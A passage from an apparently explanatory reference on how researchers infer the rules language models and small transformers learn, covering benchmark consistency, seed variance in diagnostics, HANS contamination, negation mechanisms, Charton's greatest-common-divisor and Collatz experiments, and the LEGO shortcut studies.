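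The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average for these five models fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

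Random errors alone would produce some of this gap. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A lower consistency score therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a rule that fails on certain variants. To show that, researchers would have to find that it repeatedly fails on the same variant while succeeding on the others.

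Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't show how models do on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs may have followed the right rule but misread the picture.

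### How reliable are the tests?

Two copies of a model can do equally well on ordinary tasks but differ on a diagnostic test. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained five copies of BERT base and five of BERT large, changing only the random seed. They ran three tests for social stereotypes. One of these, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a contrasting one, so a neutral model would score 50%.

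For stereotypes about religion, the copies of BERT base averaged 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Another test, StereoSet, gave the same copies an average of 51.8%, which is almost neutral. Their accuracy on an ordinary sentiment task had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Aribandi and colleagues recommend limiting conclusions to the particular copy tested and trying new diagnostic tests on several copies.

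HANS scores also vary with the random seed. *UNMASK* (2026) trained BERT with three seeds, and BERT's accuracy where lexical overlap misleads averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Accuracy averaged 1.4% for misleading subsequences and 5.3% for misleading constituents, and varied much less. The exact scores therefore mean little, but all three averages are far below 50%, so McCoy and colleagues' main finding holds.

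A more serious problem for newer models is that test items can end up in their training data, which might raise their scores. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentence pairs, built from the same templates as HANS, to BERT's training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every category. The training also helped with a different kind of sentence, comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", but less reliably. Where the shortcut misleads, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short comparisons and from 26% to 33% on long ones.

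In another run, the extra training left out all pairs in which a passive premise implies the hypothesis but kept those in which it doesn't. BERT's accuracy on the omitted pairs fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that nothing follows from a passive sentence. A high HANS score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason about sentence structure if the model may have been trained on HANS or its templates.

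To reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers, Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about a fifth of them. Caliper changes existing questions instead, which makes its results harder to interpret. If a model had memorised answers to the original CRASS questions, its accuracy would also fall because the placeholders made those questions harder to recognise.

A model may also recognise a test without having memorised its answers. GPT-5 recognised the GPT-2 name circuit when researchers used that circuit to evaluate agents, and HANS contains many distinctive sentences about doctors, lawyers and actors. A model could learn to avoid the shortcut on such sentences yet still use it elsewhere. Researchers can check for this by putting the same grammatical contrasts into ordinary-looking text and seeing whether the score changes.

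The test itself may also contain errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the error cases they checked. A diagnostic test is particularly vulnerable if thousands of its items come from one template, because a mistake in the template affects all of them.

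### One wrong answer, several possible causes

Even a reliable test doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...". The models preferred the right answer to the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with over 90% of the same prompts without "not". Adding "not" still shifted the models' preferences in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but often by too little to change their answers.

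Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". They restricted these layers so that each position could attend only to itself and the first token, which usually serves as an attention sink. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45% to 66% in Mistral 7B and from 51% to 68% in Llama 3.1 8B. These gains are somewhat inflated, because they tried starting the restriction at different layers and reported the best result for each model.

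Yoon and colleagues found a different weakness in the models they examined, which included a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The word "not" made certain heads attend less to "Spain", which weakened the model's support for "Madrid". Interventions confirmed that the change in attention weights mattered more than any change in the value vectors. When a model strongly favoured "Madrid", the reduction was sometimes too small to change the answer.

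Both explanations could apply to the same model, but they suggest different remedies. Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in the later layers, while Yoon and colleagues trained models to shift their preferences further when confidence in the original answer was higher. A researcher who knew only that a model had answered "Madrid" could not tell which remedy was more likely to help.

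## Can inputs and outputs alone show what rule a transformer learned?

Researchers have found rules that predict nearly every answer a small transformer gives to arithmetic problems, including the wrong ones, without examining its attention weights or hidden states. They could do this because mathematics narrows down the rules a model might have learned. The outputs show which rule fits, but not how the model computes it.

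### Three rules for the greatest common divisor

Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two whole numbers, such as 4 for 8 and 12. The models had four layers and learned only from examples. Each example gave a random pair of numbers up to a million, written digit by digit, and the correct answer. Charton trained separate models on numbers written in different bases.

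In base 10, the model was right for 84.7% of random pairs. Charton then tested about 1,000 pairs for each divisor from 1 to 100, and the model got only 13 of these divisors right. The two results are compatible because most random pairs have a small greatest common divisor. The share of pairs with divisor k is

6 / (π²k²)

which is 61% for 1, 15% for 2 and only 0.6% for 10.

| Base | Correct on random pairs | Divisors from 1 to 100 it gets right |
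|---|---|---|
| 997 | 61.3% | 1 |
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

The base-997 model was right only when the answer was 1. It could reach 61.3% by answering 1 every time.

Three rules describe the models' answers:

- Pairs with the same greatest common divisor get the same answer about 99.9% of the time.
- The model is right about products of primes that divide the base, up to some limit. In base 10, these are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.
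- For every other pair, it gives the largest of these numbers that divides the correct answer.

In base 2, the rules amount to counting the zeros at the end of each number. For 8 (1000) and 12 (1100), the counts are three and two. The model uses the smaller count and outputs 2² = 4, which is the correct greatest common divisor. For 7 (111) and 14 (1110), the smaller count is zero, so the model outputs 2⁰ = 1 instead of 7. In base 10, the model outputs 5 for a pair whose greatest common divisor is 15.

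The rules also explain the 84.7%. Adding up the shares of random pairs for the 13 divisors on the list gives 84.3%. (Charton's appendix predicts 88.6%, but its formula for bases with several prime factors appears to be wrong.)

A description that also predicts the model's errors is much stronger evidence than a high score. One definition of faithfulness near the start of this reference requires that an explanation let an observer predict a model's output, and by that definition these rules do about as well as any explanation could.

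Charton infers that the models test divisibility by looking at the last digits. In base 10, the last digit shows whether 2 or 5 divides a number, but not whether 3 does. The outputs fit this explanation well, but it is less certain that the models learn only what they can tell from the last two digits, as Charton also claims. That fits bases 210 and 420 but not base 10, where recognising a multiple of 8 takes three digits and a multiple of 16 takes four.

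### How training data changed the rules

The list of divisors a model gets right can grow during training. One base-1000 model made no visible progress for about 100 rounds of 300,000 examples each. Then its accuracy on pairs with divisor 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% in five rounds, although 3 doesn't divide 1,000. Charton revised the rules to allow for small primes such as 3.

Researchers therefore have to test each model to find its list, but the list then also predicts the model's wrong answers. For example, the best models trained with more small numbers had not learned 49, and they answered 7 when the correct answer was 49 and 14 when it was 98.

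The training pairs greatly affected how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the models got right, as the table shows. "More small numbers" means that one-digit numbers were as common in training as six-digit ones.

| Training pairs | Base 10 | Best base | Do the rules hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13 | 38 | Yes |
| More small numbers | 48 | 73 | Yes, with more primes |
| More small numbers and more large divisors | 65 | 91 | Yes, with more primes |
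| All divisors equally common | Up to 17 | 99 | Only partly |

When all divisors were equally common, a base-10 model scored 81% on random pairs after 266 rounds, 6% after 267 and 4% after 268, but it got 14 or 15 divisors right each time.

The model was still sorting pairs into groups by the divisors of the base. One group held all pairs whose greatest common divisor is divisible by neither 2 nor 5, such as 1, 3, 7, 9 or 11. After round 266, the model answered 1 for this group. A round later it answered 19 for about half of these pairs and mostly 11 for the others, and then 73 for all of them. In random pairs, 1 is by far the most common divisor in the group, so it is the best single guess. When all divisors are equally common, no guess is better than another, and the model's answer drifts. Since 61% of random pairs have 1 as their greatest common divisor, the overall score falls sharply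 whenever the model gives another answer for this group.

In base 1000, even this weaker description failed. After 400 training rounds, a model gave 18 different answers to pairs in the same group, none of them more than 13% of the time. By round 740 it had learned many more divisors and got 95 of the 100 right, but its accuracy was only 43% when the correct answer was 1, and no simple rule predicted its errors any longer.

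### Partly correct answers in linear algebra

Charton contrasts studying inputs and outputs with studying a model's parameters, not with reading attention maps. An earlier paper, *What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022), also leaves attention maps aside. It examines the errors of transformers trained on matrix problems and argues against the view that transformers are black boxes.

In one task, the model had to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of symmetric 5 × 5 matrices. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and that number is its eigenvalue.) The model solved 92.0% of the problems, but its eigenvalues were within 1% of the correct ones in 99.9% of cases. For 6 × 6 matrices, it solved only 43%, but its eigenvalues were within 1% in 99.6% of cases. The errors were mostly in the eigenvectors, which should be at right angles to each other.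 In 90% of the failures on 5 × 5 matrices, at least one of these angles was off by more than 0.03 radians, or about 1.7 degrees.

Another model learned to invert matrices and succeeded on 89.0% of them. It usually failed on matrices with a large condition number, for which a small error in the inverse has a large effect when the matrix is multiplied by that inverse. By checking whether the condition number was below 62, Charton could correctly predict in 98.0% of cases whether the model would succeed, without running it.

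These results are less complete than the rules for divisors because they don't predict the model's actual answer. The condition number is also weak evidence of how the model inverts a matrix, since any method that makes small errors would do poorly on the same matrices.

Charton also argues that the models don't merely interpolate between memorised examples. Some models trained on varied 8 × 8 matrices found the eigenvalues almost perfectly when all the eigenvalues were positive, although only about 0.4% of the training matrices were of this kind. But the training set had 36 million examples, so the models had still seen more than 140,000 such matrices. The fact that almost no test matrix had appeared in training is stronger evidence for Charton's claim.

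### A rule without a mechanism

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, applied the same method to a harder function, based on the Collatz sequence. Starting from an odd number n, replace it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halve it until the result is odd. Starting from 13, for example, the numbers are 13, 20, 10 and 5, so the answer is 5. If the first operation takes k steps and the halving takes k′ steps, the answer is

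((3/2)ᵏ (n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′

For 13, k is 1 and k′ is 2, which gives (21 − 1)/4 = 5.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32, but all the models learned the same groups of numbers in the same order. Each group had its own values of k and k′, which depend only on the last binary digits of n. The base-11 model, for example, gave correct answers almost exclusively for numbers ending in 001 or 1011 in binary. These make up 37.5% of odd numbers, and the model's accuracy was 37.3%.

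The errors were regular too. When k′ was larger than any value a model had learned, the model used the largest value it had learned. The base-11 model had learned only k′ = 1, so under this rule it would answer 10 for 13, stopping one halving too early. Such rules accounted for over 99% of predictions for the values of k that a model had learned, and 85% to 95% for larger values.

This account of the algorithms the models learned is missing an important step, although the paper's abstract calls it full. In an even base, a number's last digits show at least part of its binary ending, but in base 11 the binary ending depends on all the digits. Charton and Narayanan write that it "remains a mystery" how odd-base models obtain this information. They trained other models to convert numbers from one base to another, and nearly all of them failed. Odd-base models also failed when the task was to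 output only k and k′, and always output 1 and 1. The outputs therefore show that the model distinguishes numbers by their binary endings, but not how it does so.

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts that transformers learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, by one of two algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza". If two models always give the right sum, their answers can't show which algorithm each one uses. Similarly, the bracket models discussed earlier could have very different attention maps but be almost equally accurate.

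The divisor rules don't show how a model computes its answers either. In base 30, a one-layer model with under 300,000 parameters was right for 93.3% of random pairs, and a 24-layer model with 714 million parameters was right for 93.4%. Recurrent networks gave similar results. Strictly speaking, the experiments reveal the function a model computes, although Charton writes that they reveal the algorithm it implements.

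### LEGO and the counting shortcut

Other researchers have combined tests of a model's outputs with probes and attention maps. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, designed a task in which a model has to follow a chain of assignments given in random order, such as

a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = +b

Each variable is either 1 or −1. The obvious method is to go through the chain one step at a time: a is 1, so b is −1, c is −1 and d is 1.

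The last variable in the chain also has a shortcut. It is the only one that appears just once, and its value is 1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. Here there are two minus signs, so d is 1. This always works in the basic task, but it can fail if the input repeats a clause. In "a = +1; b = −a; b = −a", there are two minus signs, but b is −1.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT, a similar model whose layers all share the same weights, on chains of 12 variables. Both learned to solve new examples of the same length. Accuracy on each variable, unlike overall accuracy, suggested that the models had used a shortcut early in training. When they started from random weights, accuracy on the last variable improved before accuracy on almost all the others, although a model that worked step by step should learn it last. The researchers suggest that the models were "perhaps"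 counting minus signs. Later in training, accuracy on the last variable fell before rising again with the rest, as if the models had replaced the shortcut with a method that worked on every variable.

Zhang and colleagues then trained some models on the first five variables and others on the first five and the last. The second group did worse on the variables in between, even though the additional information should have helped. This fits the idea that the shortcut interfered with learning the chain. A more direct test would be to give the models inputs with repeated clauses, where counting minus signs gives the wrong answer.

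### Length tests, probes and attention in LEGO

Testing the two models on longer chains revealed a difference that ordinary accuracy did not. Zhang and colleagues trained them on the first six variables and tested all 12. BERT was only somewhat better than chance on the seventh variable, while ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth. ALBERT applies the same layer repeatedly, which would suit a method that resolves one variable per layer.

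To check whether ALBERT works this way, the researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to read each variable's value from its hidden state. Variables further along the chain became readable in later layers, and this progression was closer to a straight line in ALBERT than in BERT, though not perfectly straight. They treat this as evidence that ALBERT leans towards a step-by-step method.

Some of their other results count against a strict version of this idea. The models had 12 layers, so they could not resolve a chain of 20 variables at one step per layer. Yet models trained on the first 14 variables of such chains generalized to the remaining six better than models trained on shorter chains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models may have found a more compact method.

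They also asked why BERT handled longer chains much better after pretraining on ordinary text. In the pretrained model's attention maps, some heads linked identical tokens and others linked neighbouring ones. Both patterns would be useful for LEGO, where a model has to connect the "b" in one clause with the "b" in another and pass values from one side of an equals sign to the other.

To test whether these patterns help, the researchers took a BERT with random weights and trained two heads in each layer to reproduce them on random tokens. After learning LEGO, this model also did much better on longer chains, although it had never seen ordinary text. This is better evidence than the attention maps alone because the researchers created the patterns themselves and then measured the effect. The experiment shows that the patterns can provide much of the benefit of pretraining, but not that pretrained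 BERT relies on those particular heads.

### Later work with LEGO

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, used LEGO to study models that write out each intermediate value. They proved that the kind of operation in the chain determines how far a simplified one-layer transformer can generalize beyond its training length.

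In the easier case, exactly one operation leads from any value to any other. On a clock with six hours, for example, only one shift takes 2 to 5. A model trained on short chains then also works on much longer ones. In the harder case, many operations have the same effect on a value. If the operations reorder five objects, for example, 24 of them move the object in second place to fifth. The model then works only on chains up to a fixed multiple of the training length. According to the proof, the difference arises because attention concentrates on the relevant clauses in the easier case but partly goes to distracting ones in the harder case.

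Experiments on both kinds of operation agreed with the theory. Attention is informative here because Huang and colleagues derived its role from the model's equations instead of inferring it from an attention map. But the proof covers one simplified layer without position encoding, so it doesn't explain how BERT or ALBERT solves the task.

*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) trained BERT and ALBERT on several versions of LEGO in turn. The models learned chains of four variables and were also tested on the fifth and sixth. As in the original study, ALBERT handled the longer chains, while BERT's accuracy on them was close to chance. ALBERT also learned each new version faster than the last, while BERT benefited less from its earlier training.

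To explain this, Redman and colleagues looked at attention in small versions of the models with one head per layer. In ALBERT, tokens attended mostly to the preceding clause, as a step-by-step method would require. In BERT's later layers, they attended mostly to a single token in the first clause, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a shortcut.

The length tests are more convincing than this reading of the maps. A column of attention to one early token could also be an attention sink, which may contribute almost nothing to the output. Redman and colleagues acknowledge that further tests must establish whether ALBERT's attention carries out a loop. ALBERT also had trouble with chains that combined the versions it had learned separately, so if it learned a loop, it did not apply that loop freely to new combinations. With some old examples mixed into training, it reached nearly 60%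 on the fifth variable, compared with 85% after training on combined chains from the start.

### When the possible rules are known

Charton could check the divisor rules so thoroughly because the task is unusual. Every input has one correct answer, researchers can use number theory to predict what a partly trained model might do instead, and a computer can generate as many new pairs as needed for each divisor. If a model answers 5 when the correct answer is 15, the mistake suggests that it recognises the divisor 5 but not 3.

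Even then, Charton's tests establish the rules only for numbers up to a million. LEGO shows that a model can be accurate on chains of one length and fail on slightly longer ones.

The possible rules are harder to list for language tasks. HANS tests for three shortcuts, and even word overlap only approximates BERT's behaviour. A model's answer about a film review may depend on particular words, their order, the length of the text or a combination that nobody has thought to test. Researchers can rule out particular explanations by changing these features, but they can't check every possible rule the way Charton could check every divisor from 1 to 100.
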